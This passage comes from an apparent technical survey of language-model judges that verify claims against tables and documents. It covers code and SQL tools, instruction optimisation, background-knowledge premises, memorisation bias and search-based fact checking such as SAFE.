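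*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that the multiplication errors of larger Qwen2.5 models are concentrated on problems with many carries, such as 34 × 29, while small models also fail at random on easy problems. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that arithmetic gets worse as numbers grow, particularly in multiplication, and that this also causes trouble with practical tasks involving time.

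The three leading models that Bie and colleagues tested date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. For a large judge that checks everyday claims, computing is likely to be the smallest of the four problems. It is a bigger problem for small judges. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their 1-billion-parameter judge and the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck both scored close to chance on claims from school mathematics.

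Bie and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only system that stayed accurate on long sums. It still made a few mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it miscopied the result. An operator can prevent the copying errors by having the program make the final comparison, so the model never retypes the number.

### A table claim worked through in code

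Saha and colleagues print part of a mining company's table of water use from 2017 to 2023. The claim is that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of all operational water use across all years. The table has one block of rows for all operations and another for mining operations, with the same row names in both.

The claim is about "all operational water use", so the right block is "All Operations". "Across all years" most naturally means the seven-year total of water reused divided by the seven-year total of water used.

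The rounding rule should come before the calculation, so that the answer can't influence it. A simple rule is that a figure with *d* decimal places matches if

|computed − claimed| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ

Code can allow for rounding by accepting any source value within half a unit of the last digit given in the claim. A claim of 55.82 then matches values from 55.815 to 55.825, and a claim of 56% matches values from 55.5% to 56.5%. For £4.2 million, the tolerance is half of £0.1 million, or £50,000.

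```python
reused = [168358, 134131, 138812, 157641, 148914, 174688, 176563]

used = {
    "All Operations":
        [315784, 250449, 256074, 275925, 275931, 302835, 291931],
    "Mining Operations":
        [242687, 180823, 184034, 205381, 200867, 234691, 220788],
}

def check(block, claimed, decimals):
    share = 100 * sum(reused) / sum(used[block])
    tolerance = 0.5 * 10 ** -decimals
    return round(share, 2), abs(share - claimed) <= tolerance

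check("All Operations", 55.82, 2)      # (55.82, True)
check("Mining Operations", 55.82, 2)   # (74.81, False)
```

The reused-water figures happen to be identical in the two blocks, so the code lists them once. The totals for all operations are 1,099,107 and 1,968,929 megalitres. The first is 55.82% of the second, so the claim is supported.

The last line runs the same code on the wrong block. Its arithmetic is correct and it produces no error message, but the result is 74.81% and the judge would reject a supported claim. A search for the row name alone would find both blocks, so this is an easy mistake to make. Other reasonable-looking choices fail too:

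| What the code computes | Result | Verdict on 55.82% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year totals, all operations | 55.82% | Accept |
| Average of the seven yearly percentages, all operations | 55.76% | Reject |
| 2023 only, all operations | 53.31% | Reject |
| Seven-year totals, mining operations | 74.81% | Reject |

The average of the yearly percentages is only 0.06 points away from the claim. A looser tolerance would accept the claim despite the wrong operation, but would also accept slightly wrong claims.

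Saha and colleagues' own system uses no code, and their printed example shows the risk. The model correctly totals the reused water at 1,099,107 megalitres, but then writes the division as 1,999,107 / 1,968,929 and gives 55.82%, when that division comes to 101.5%. The slip may be a misprint in the paper, but a reader can't tell whether the model calculated the percentage or repeated it from the claim.

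### SQL and Python on four sets of tables

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of code for this kind of claim. It compares judges that only reason in words with judges that can also query the table in SQL, a standard database language, or write Python. The SQL judge alternates between reasoning and queries, so it can look at one result before choosing the next step. All the judges start with the same short instruction to verify the claim against the table.

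The claims come from four datasets. TabFact has 8,609 test claims about Wikipedia tables, SciTab has 429 from computer science papers, PubHealthTab has 180 about public health, and MMSci has 1,038 about scientific tables. These are the accuracies before any work on the instructions:

| Judge | Method | TabFact | SciTab | PubHealthTab | MMSci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chain of thought | 77.6 | 64.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
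| Qwen3-8B | SQL | 83.8 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Python | 82.0 | 57.1 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Chain of thought | 84.5 | 66.4 | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | SQL | 86.4 | 61.5 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Python | 85.9 | 58.0 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

SQL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on TabFact by 6.2 points, a difference of more than 500 claims, which is too many to be chance. It lowered the model's accuracy on SciTab by 3 points, but that is only about 13 claims and could be chance. However, SQL also lowered the SciTab scores of the other five models in the study by 4.9 to 9.3 points, so the harm on that dataset is probably real.

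SQL helps less consistently on TabFact. It helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a sample of 400 TabFact claims, but hurt both sizes of Google's Gemma 3. For Qwen3-32B, it is unclear whether SQL helped, because Du and colleagues report two different scores for the same set-up: 86.4 in their main results and 82.8 in a later comparison of tools. Chain of thought scored 84.5, so SQL either helped or hurt by about two points.

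Part of the gain on TabFact may also have little to do with calculation. TabFact has only the labels "supports" and "refutes", but the judges could also answer "not enough info", which was always wrong. With chain of thought, Qwen3-32B gave this answer for 426 claims, almost a third of its 1,338 errors. Qwen3-8B's accuracy and F1 scores suggest that it gave this answer for roughly 7% of claims with chain of thought and about half as many with SQL. Removing the unused label might have closed some of the gap without any code.

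Du and colleagues read 20 of the mistakes made on SciTab by each of Qwen3-32B's two code-using versions, and put some in more than one category. For the Python judge, 14 of the 20 involved problems with the data, such as a wrong label, information missing from the table, or a claim about "significance" that didn't define the word. Six involved faulty code, including four programs that failed to run. For the SQL judge, nine of the 20 involved bad reasoning, often because the judge checked only part of a complex claim. These samples are small, but they suggest that exact arithmetic would fix few of the errors on this dataset.

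The Python judge did worse than the SQL judge on SciTab partly because it often typed the table or individual cells into its program and made mistakes in doing so, whereas a SQL query reads values from the stored table. The Python judge was also too strict when comparing numbers. Du and colleagues read 100 claims closely and found that only the SQL judge was right on 17 of them, and only the Python judge on 7.

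### Better instructions and fewer tool calls

Du and colleagues also used COPRO, MiPROv2 and SIMBA, three programs that search for better instructions. Each has a language model write new instructions and tests them on labelled claims, 100 in this case. COPRO builds on the instructions that have scored best so far. MiPROv2 also uses information about the task and searches more efficiently. SIMBA has the model compare its successful and unsuccessful attempts and add rules based on the differences.

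The effect on Qwen3-32B's SQL judge was surprising. On SciTab, the best instructions were the ones that made it use SQL least:

| Instructions | Claims on which it used SQL | SciTab accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 61.5 |
| COPRO | 93% | 62.0 |
| MiPROv2 | 70.6% | 61.5 |
| SIMBA | 35.4% | 66.2 |

With the original instructions, only 42% of the SQL executions succeeded. COPRO made a query compulsory, and the success rate fell to 12%. SIMBA instead added an instruction to finish immediately if the table already contained the answer, along with rules about meaning, such as that a table of F-scores does not support a claim about accuracy. The 4.7-point gain therefore probably came mostly from fewer pointless queries and better reading, and little of it from more exact arithmetic.

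The Python judge gained even more from SIMBA on this dataset, going from 58.0% to 69.2%. It judged only two more claims correctly than chain of thought with optimised instructions, which scored 68.8%, and chain of thought reached 70.2% when MiPROv2 tested its instructions on TabFact claims alone. On TabFact, chain of thought reached 86.9%, slightly above the best SQL score. With optimised instructions, code gave Qwen3-32B no clear advantage over chain of thought on either dataset.

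Code still helped the smaller model on TabFact. Qwen3-8B's best score there with chain of thought was 80.3%, compared with 83.8% for SQL with the original instructions and 84.8% for Python with SIMBA's instructions. On SciTab, however, chain of thought was still ahead by about four points. A small judge may calculate badly, but it also makes mistakes when using code tools.

Du and colleagues read 50 SciTab claims and found five that Qwen3-8B got right with chain of thought but wrong with SQL. All five SQL mistakes were due to tool errors. The model put the table in the wrong format or broke the rules for calling the tool, then gave up and answered "refutes" or "not enough info". A failed query is not evidence about the claim, so an operator should record it as a failure rather than as a verdict.

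On the same 50 claims, Qwen3-32B did better with SQL (78%) than with chain of thought (70%). The sample happened to favor SQL, since with the same instructions the model scored only 61.5% with SQL on all 429 claims, against 68.8% with chain of thought. The model judged six of the 50 claims correctly only with SQL. On four of those six, when using chain of thought, it had misunderstood which direction was better, for example by treating a lower error rate as a worse result. Running queries may have made the model look at the table again, but it could have corrected those four errors without calculating anything.

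Du and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B more specialised tools, which were ready-made functions for table tasks such as fetching a row by name. They tried these functions singly and in sets of up to ten, but none of these setups did better overall than the SQL judge with SIMBA's instructions.

### Checking mathematical answers

Code should be better at checking mathematics than tables, because mathematical claims are precise. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge with three tools: a mathematics checker that runs code, a general code checker and web search. The judge picks the better of two answers to a question, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. It first decides which tools are relevant, then runs them on each answer and sees the results before choosing.

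A harder test used 116 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, that GPT-4o had failed to solve. For each problem, judges chose between the correct answer and GPT-4o's wrong one. Judges with tools chose correctly only about 56% of the time. A judge called ArenaHard, which uses GPT-4o without tools but writes its own answer before comparing the two, did better than every judge with tools.

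The choice of problems probably explains much of this. GSM8K's arithmetic is easy, so GPT-4o probably failed most of these problems because it misunderstood them. The judge with tools also relied on GPT-4o, and a program based on the same misunderstanding will calculate the same wrong answer.

On 483 problems from another dataset, RewardMATH, tools helped:

| GPT-4o judge | Without tools | With tools |
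|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| ArenaHard prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

Most of the improvement from 75.4% to 92.8% came from changing the prompt, which alone brought 12.5 of the 17.3 points, so the improvement is weaker evidence for code than it first appears. Adding tools to the better prompt brought a further 4.6 points. That gain is useful, but it also includes the effect of the extra steps around the tools.

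Those steps seem to matter. When Findeis and colleagues left them out and just gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search, it did no better than it had without tools on any of the four datasets they tried. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often stopped following the required output format.

Another option is to train a judge to use tools. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model compares an answer to a scientific question with a known correct answer. This is easier than checking a claim against a document, because the model doesn't have to search for the figures. Many of the remaining difficulties are in converting, calculating and comparing, where code should help most. When Feng and colleagues examined existing methods, calculation was the largest cause of errors.

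The trained model scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult cases, compared with 84.1% for the model it started from and 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3. The trained model wrote about 95 tokens (pieces of words) per verdict, compared with 870 for the original model. The original model had neither the tools nor the training, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Feng and colleagues taught the model to use tools in two stages. They first trained it on short, successful examples of tool use. Without this stage, it made faulty calls and often got stuck repeating them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model gained 1 point for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it had used a tool, and lost 0.5 for a wrong verdict without one. This second stage raised accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0% on cases where the model used a tool. The interpreter itself did not change,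 so the gain must have come from better decisions about when and how to use it.

In one of their examples, the model made a mistake that no calculator can catch. The answer to be checked was −7.00 kJ/mol, and the correct answer was 5.48 × 10²² eV/mole. The model left out the minus sign when it entered 7.0 kJ/mol into the converter, and got 4.37 × 10²² eV/mole. It correctly rejected the answer because the numbers differed. If the correct answer had been 4.37 × 10²² eV/mole, the model would probably have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

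The rounding rule in their prompt treats two values as equal if they match after rounding to two decimal places. This works for 2.909 and 32/11, but it also treats 0.001 and 0.004 as equal. A rule based on the precision of the claimed figure, like the one in the water example, avoids this.

### Dividing the check among several models

Saha and colleagues divided the work differently, among a planner that chooses the rows and the operation, an executor that does the calculation in words, and a verifier that checks the result. The executor can send the task back for a new plan, and the verifier can send it back to the executor for another try. If most errors came from choosing the wrong rows or operation, this division might help even without a calculator.

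For their largest model, with 235 billion parameters, it made almost no difference. With GPT-20B, a separate model, as the verifier, macro-F1 on SciTab was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ordinary chain of thought. On SemTab, another set of scientific tables, both scored 0.89.

Llama 8B seemed to benefit much more. With GPT-20B again as the verifier, its scores rose from 0.53 to 0.65 on SciTab and from 0.76 to 0.86 on SemTab. When Llama played all three roles itself, its scores fell to 0.45 and 0.60, lower than when it worked alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from GPT-20B. Saha and colleagues' comparison doesn't include GPT-20B alone, so the planner and executor may have added nothing.

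The system was also slow, taking 110 minutes to check 300 SciTab claims with Mistral 7B as planner and executor, compared with 4 minutes for chain of thought. GPT-20B was also the model that rejected the $750 million loan claim, so adding a second model can introduce a tolerance that the operator didn't choose.

### Which parts to leave to the program

Code, however, is weak at reading. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compared a code-based checker with language models on 744 checks of simulated phone calls about electricity bills. Many of the checks tested whether the agent had stated the right figure, within a given tolerance. The checker had to recognize spoken forms such as "sixty-five fifty-two" for $65.52 and work out what the figure referred to.

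One model agreed with the code on 99.1% of checks and another on 98.9%. When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, the model was right in seven and the code in eight. All the code's mistakes came from interpreting speech, such as mistaking a postcode for an amount or the number of payments for the number of months. The models' mistakes included overlooking evidence and giving verdicts that didn't match their own findings.

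This suggests letting the model interpret the language and the program do the rest. No study here has tested the whole arrangement below, but each part addresses a failure described above:

- The model names the cells it needs, and the program copies their values from the table. This avoids the typing mistakes of Du and colleagues' Python judge.
- Each cell reference includes the block heading and the unit. If a row name matches more than one row, the program stops and asks the model to choose.
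- The program calculates the result and compares it with the claim, using a tolerance that the operator set in the label definition.
- If the program crashes, the judge tries again or falls back on chain of thought. It doesn't treat the crash as "not enough evidence".
- If the table states the answer directly, the judge skips the code.

The program still can't detect when the model has picked the mining rows for a claim about all operations. A person can usually spot this error in a few seconds if the judge's output shows the chosen cells and their headings next to the claim.

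## Missing background knowledge, and how to supply it

Some verdicts depend on facts that can't be calculated. Li and colleagues listed missing commonsense knowledge among the errors that should be easier to fix, and suggested adding the necessary facts to the prompt. Adding a fact takes only a sentence, but large models already contain most of the facts an operator would add, along with many that they shouldn't use. The operator therefore mainly has to decide which knowledge the model may use to reach a verdict.

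### The premises that nobody states

Suppose the evidence is that a probe found H2O in a crater, and the claim is that it found water there. Written out in full, the reasoning has three lines:

- *Evidence:* The probe found H2O in the crater.
- *Unstated premise:* H2O is water.
- *Claim:* The probe found water in the crater.

Without the second line, the claim doesn't follow. Argumentation theory calls an argument with a missing part an enthymeme. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (2021) gives the example of a detective who concludes from a dog's silence that the midnight visitor was someone the dog knew well. The detective leaves out the premise that dogs generally bark at people they don't know.

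A second example comes from the news articles in the collection of Seo and colleagues. The verdict turned on whether "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club, which takes two premises:

- "United" in this article means Manchester United.
- The Red Devils are Manchester United.

The first comes from the context and the second from knowledge of football. The judge supplied both and accepted the claim, but an annotator who had never heard the nickname could reasonably have rejected the claim.

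Unless a claim copies the evidence word for word, it almost always needs some background premise, even if it's just that two words mean the same thing. Readers supply familiar premises without noticing, so they disagree only over less familiar ones. Seo and colleagues classified about 32 of their 1,749 claims (under 2%) as depending on knowledge that some readers lack, though they read only a fifth of the claims.

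Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, sort missing knowledge into facts that anyone can look up, commonsense about everyday life, and "localized" facts that belong to one particular text. A slightly finer division is more useful for choosing a remedy:

| Kind of premise | Example | Where the judge can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | H2O is water | Memory, or a glossary |
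| Everyday facts | People who are hurting might cry | Memory |
| Specialist facts | In physics, *g* is 9.8 m/s² | Memory, or notes on the field |
| Public facts about particular people or events | The Red Devils are Manchester United | A list of names, or a search |
| Facts that belong to one text | Dan is 72 years old | Only the evidence |

Nobody can infer Dan's age if the text leaves it out, so a claim that depends on it should get "not enough evidence".

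For the other kinds of background knowledge, large models often know about as much as the people who label the data. Sanyal and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human readers on samples from ten datasets and found them about equally good at cases where an everyday or public fact was missing. A note that H2O is water is therefore unlikely to change many of a large judge's verdicts. Notes should matter more for small judges, obscure fields and facts newer than the judge's training data.

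### Rejecting a claim because a premise is unstated

Rao and Callison-Burch call a judge overcautious when it demands explicit evidence for every component of a claim. Overcaution accounted for 41.4% of their small judge's errors on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. In the earlier example about the 1,000 Genomes project, the number missing from the document is part of the project's name, so a judge that had heard of the project would probably not have looked for the number there.

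The 41.4% probably overstates how often missing knowledge is to blame. Rao and Callison-Burch's definition also includes cases where the judge rejects a claim even though the evidence supports most of its parts. If a claim needs support for every part, as it does under the "according to" test, some of those rejections were correct. Rao and Callison-Burch also don't count how many of the overcautious verdicts an extra fact would have changed.

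Larger judges can be overcautious for a different reason. The ones Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues studied had the knowledge they needed but often required details to appear word for word, so a glossary would not have helped.

### Accepting a claim from memory

The opposite error is to accept a claim because the model remembers it as true, although the evidence doesn't support it. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured this with pairs of short sentences. In one pair, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". That doesn't imply that he is a politician, so a judge that still accepts the second sentence is probably relying on something other than the first.

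They also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were about twice as likely to wrongly report an implication when they had labeled the second sentence true. The test is slightly noisy because a manual check found that about 10% of the random replacements did imply the second sentence.

McKenna and colleagues found that models use names to retrieve these memories, and they also tested versions with placeholders, such as "location X exports tons of food Y". An operator can use the same substitution to check a judge. If the verdict changes when placeholders replace the names, the judge was probably relying on memorized information about them. However, placeholders also hide background knowledge that the judge can legitimately use, such as the nickname of a football club.

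*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias does harm only when the model doesn't judge the first sentence to be true. Its method therefore uses only first sentences that the model judges to be true, which improved the accuracy of two models. This works for general questions about whether one verb implies another, but a judge can't choose its evidence this way.

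*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that uses whole documents. Judges labeled a claim and cited the sentences that justified the label. Deng and colleagues then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, four times in all. Every claim started out either supported or contradicted, so a judge that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough evidence" once it is gone. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each judge kept. FEVER contains claims about Wikipedia articles, and the last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Deng and colleagues trained on FEVER.

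| Judge | Accuracy on FEVER, full document | Share left after first deletion | Share left after fourth | Share left after fourth, SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% | 7% |
| Llama, ordinary training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% | 85% |
| Llama, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

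The figures after the first deletion overstate the role of memory, because evidence can remain if the document supports the claim in several places or if the judge cited the wrong sentence. The figures after the fourth deletion are more informative. GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER but almost none on SciFact, perhaps because it has memorized more about the subjects of Wikipedia articles than about the findings of research papers.

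Ordinary training produced the highest accuracy in the table, but the resulting judge's verdicts barely depended on the evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this to stored knowledge. A simpler possibility is that they left claims labelled "not enough evidence" out of the data, so the model may just have learned that this label is never correct.

To fix this, they showed the model each training claim twice, once with the full document and once with the relevant sentences removed and "not enough evidence" as the correct answer. To avoid leaving support in by accident, they used three other models to look for relevant sentences that the annotators had missed. The training almost eliminated the problem on FEVER, and the effect carried over to scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims.

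Training with the deletion cases also lowered accuracy on the climate claims, from 84.8% to 74.9%. All of these claims had evidence for or against them, so training the model not to rely on memory probably made it answer "not enough evidence" too often.

### When memory and the evidence disagree

Memory can also make a judge reject a claim that the evidence supports. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen judges grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, either a random entity of the same type or a plausible alternative. A judge should grade by whatever reference it is given, and half of the answers matched that reference.

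On SciQ, a dataset of science questions, random replacements cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama scored lower, so it must have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that conflicted with the reference, presumably because they matched what it had learned in training.

Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3% on SciQ, while the version that reasons before answering fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%. These results may not fully apply to judging claims against documents. Lee and colleagues warn that they tested only answer grading, and a bare reference answer gives a judge less reason to change its verdict than a passage of evidence does.

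An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave them documents, some with altered answers. The models replaced their own correct answer with a document's wrong one 31% to 63% of the time, but kept their own wrong answer over a document's correct one only 4% to 7% of the time.

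The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider how absurd the changes were. In one of these questions, the highest daily dose of the drug olanzapine is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the document gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Lee and colleagues likewise found that random replacements usually did more damage than plausible ones. Both studies also found that a model is less likely to follow the text when its own belief is strong.

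Judges can resist accurate evidence. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, repeatedly asked seven models about fact-checked claims without evidence. When a model gave the same wrong verdict every time, accurate evidence corrected it only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model. Firm beliefs do seem to make correction harder, since DeepSeek-V3 corrected 67% of its wrong verdicts when its answers without evidence had varied, compared with 41% when they had not. Some of the resistance may also be due to evidence that is hard to interpret.

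### Four ways to supply knowledge

An operator can add knowledge without searching for new evidence. They can give the judge a glossary or notes on the field, tell it what it may assume, or have it list its premises. Few experiments measure how any of these methods affects support verdicts.

**A glossary** can supply missing word meanings. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*. They used ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts, to look up how the nouns and verbs in two sentences relate. They then sorted the relations by whether they preserve meaning and put both groups in the prompt. For example, "a dog jumping with a ball in its mouth" implies "an animal with a ball" because every dog is an animal, but it doesn't imply "a cat with a ball".

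Accuracy rose by about 10% for some models, mostly on pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, so the glossary mainly reduced wrong acceptances rather than overcaution. The glossary may not account for the whole gain, because the method also has each model answer along several lines of reasoning and then settles on one answer. The sentences were also much simpler than those in most documents.

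A glossary should probably record the direction of a relation. "Every man is a person" lets a judge infer "a person called" from "a man called", but not the reverse. Entries also need a scope, because one that defines "Red Devils" as Manchester United would be wrong in an article about Belgium's national football team, which has the same nickname.

**Listing premises before the verdict** shows what the judge assumed. *VeriCoT* (2025) does this for chains of reasoning. When a step doesn't follow from what came before, a model proposes the missing premises, such as "a father is a parent", and a program discards any that conflict with the statements already established. The program doesn't catch false premises that are consistent with those statements, such as "the probe's instruments never fail", which is consistent with almost any report about a probe.

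A judge can also make any claim follow from the evidence by adding the premise "if the evidence is true, then the claim is true". *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) discusses this problem and therefore uses logical entailment only to check that a list of premises is complete, not to choose between lists.

Models are also good at justifying a verdict that someone has already chosen. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 wrote one to three steps linking a premise to a claim, and used the same method to write premises that broke the link. *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026) reports good results, but its system is given at the start whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, which a judge has to find out. Neither experiment shows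 that listing premises makes verdicts more accurate, though the list does give a person something concrete to check.

**Domain notes** are short lists of facts about a field, such as standard abbreviations, normal ranges for blood tests or the companies in a corporate group. No published study seems to have tested their effect on support verdicts. One earlier result suggests keeping them clearly separate from the evidence. When Kumar and colleagues added a reference summary to the article, Gemini seemed to require claims to match the summary too. A judge might make the same mistake with domain notes, or accept a claim that only the notes support.

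**A rule on what the judge may assume** is the easiest option, but the evidence on it is mixed. Wu and colleagues compared prompts telling GPT-4 either to rely strictly on the document or to use reasonable judgement. GPT-4 followed the document less often when told to use its judgement, and the difference grew with its confidence in its own answer. Lee and colleagues tried several ways to make GPT-4o follow the reference. The table shows how many points its accuracy fell when the reference was wrong, so lower is better. PopQA is a set of questions about people and other entities.

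| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Stronger instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |

Stronger instructions helped in every column, but most of the problem remained. Worked examples made little difference or made results worse. Chain of thought helped in three of the columns but made results much worse in the first, where the science references were absurd. Lee and colleagues think that reasoning gives the model more opportunity to bring in its prior knowledge. GPT-5's losses were small, which suggests that choosing a newer judge may help more than rewording the prompt.

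### Should a judge use background knowledge at all?

Published instructions differ on whether judges may use background knowledge. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* limits its judges to "only the supplied evidence and no outside knowledge". *LLMpedia* accepts a claim that the evidence states or that "follows directly" from it, but doesn't specify what the judge may use to draw the conclusion. A rating guide in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) counts using "elementary school-level background knowledge" as part of using the provided texts.

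The argument for strictness is that a reader who follows a citation wants to find the claim in the source, and a judge that fills gaps from memory hides that the source doesn't contain it. Deng and colleagues add that stored knowledge may be outdated or wrong. It also varies between models. On the fact-checked claims that Sun and colleagues used, accuracy without evidence ranged from 15% for Mistral 7B to 88% for Qwen3-32B. If judges may draw freely on memory, changing the model can therefore change the verdict on the same claim and source.

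Supporters of a more lenient standard can reply that nobody could follow a complete ban on outside knowledge. A judge that used none couldn't accept "water" for "H2O", and one that tries to obey the ban is likely to be overcautious. The "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues already assumes an ordinary listener, who uses some outside knowledge to understand the text.

A stronger kind of leniency would let the judge use its background knowledge to overrule false evidence. Wu and colleagues count it as an error when a model adopts a wrong dose from an altered document, and Sun and colleagues credit a judge for keeping a correct verdict when the evidence is misleading. Of the seven judges Sun and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 did best, keeping 72% of its firm, correct verdicts, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B. But if the question is whether the evidence supports the claim, keeping those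 verdicts is an error. Neither experiment shows that a judge of support should rely on its memory, because both score models on what is true, not on what the evidence supports. An operator who needs to know both whether a claim is true and whether the evidence supports it should ask the two questions separately.

The remaining disagreement is about which premises an ordinary reader would supply, since "common knowledge" is a vague boundary. On two of the datasets that Sanyal and colleagues used, which rely heavily on everyday situations, pairs of human annotators agreed only 51% and 54% of the time. Defining common knowledge by school level helps a little, but it would exclude specialist facts that every reader of a medical report knows.

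A more workable rule distinguishes premises that help the judge interpret the evidence from premises that establish part of the claim without it. "H2O is water" is the first kind. It gives no information about the probe, so the evidence must still support what the claim says about it. Sanyal and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which a text calls Brian De Palma a film director and the claim calls him an award-winning one. The missing premise, that he has won awards, establishes part of the claim with no help from the text.

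An operator could add this untested rule to the sample definition given earlier, in place of the sentence that limits the judge to the evidence, arithmetic and word meanings:

> Use the evidence and simple arithmetic. You may also use the meanings of words, facts that most adults know, and the notes below. The notes are not evidence. Before your verdict, list every outside fact you rely on. A person must be able to look up each fact without having seen this claim or this evidence. No fact may establish the claim, or any part of it, on its own. If "supported" or "contradicted" would need any other fact, answer "not enough evidence".

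The first condition rules out both "if the evidence is true, then the claim is true" and Dan's age. The second rules out De Palma's awards. The Red Devils' nickname meets both conditions, but many adults don't know it, so it would have to be in the notes.

The experiments on memory suggest that the judge may break this rule without reporting it. To check, the operator can sample "supported" verdicts, delete the sentences the judge cited from the document, and rerun the judge with the same notes. A person should then read the cases where the verdict stays the same, because another part of the document may support the claim.

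## Searching for evidence the judge does not have

Notes in the prompt help only if someone knew in advance which facts the judge would need. A judge with a search engine can look up last week's news or a minor cartoon character when it receives a claim. Search has raised accuracy in several experiments, but in two of them better instructions alone produced a large part of the gain. Search can also change the question the judge is answering.

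### When a search answers a different question

Search can help a judge decide whether a claim is true, but not whether a particular source supports it. In the earlier example about petrol prices, a search might find the $6.34 figure on another page, but the correct label for the cited article would still be "not enough evidence".

For this reason, the judge in *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of models that answer questions by searching the web, does not search. It opens only the pages the model cited for an answer, and marks the answer correct only if those pages support every requirement in the question. Some answers get the label "unverifiable", and a second, more optimistic score counts these as correct.

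*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking citations is too narrow a test for AI-written research reports, because many claims have no citation and a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Its judge therefore compares each claim with the wider literature.

An operator who wants both answers can use one judge that reads only the cited page and another that searches, so that neither confuses the page with the search results. A judge asked about one source can still safely use search to fetch that source or to look up a fact needed to understand it, such as a football club's nickname.

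### The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator

Most current methods build on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It had predecessors, including FActScore, which compared single facts with a fixed knowledge source. SAFE uses Google instead and checks a long answer in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into single facts. One might be "He won the Nobel Prize in 1922."
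2. The model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone: "Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922."
3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the user's question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes a search query, reads the short extracts (snippets) that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query, up to five times.
5. It decides whether the collected snippets support the fact.

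SAFE then combines the results for single facts into a score for the whole answer. "Supported" here means the judge found support somewhere on the web, so SAFE's scores aren't comparable with those of a judge that reads one given source.

The method needs a lot of calls. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, count one call to rewrite a fact, one to check its relevance, five to write queries, five to Google and one for the verdict:

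2 + 5 × (1 + 1) + 1 = 13

In tests, SAFE made an average of 107 searches per answer, enough to check about 21 facts with five searches each. Many of these searches are redundant, because SAFE checks every fact separately even when ten facts in a row are about the same person.

### Fewer searches

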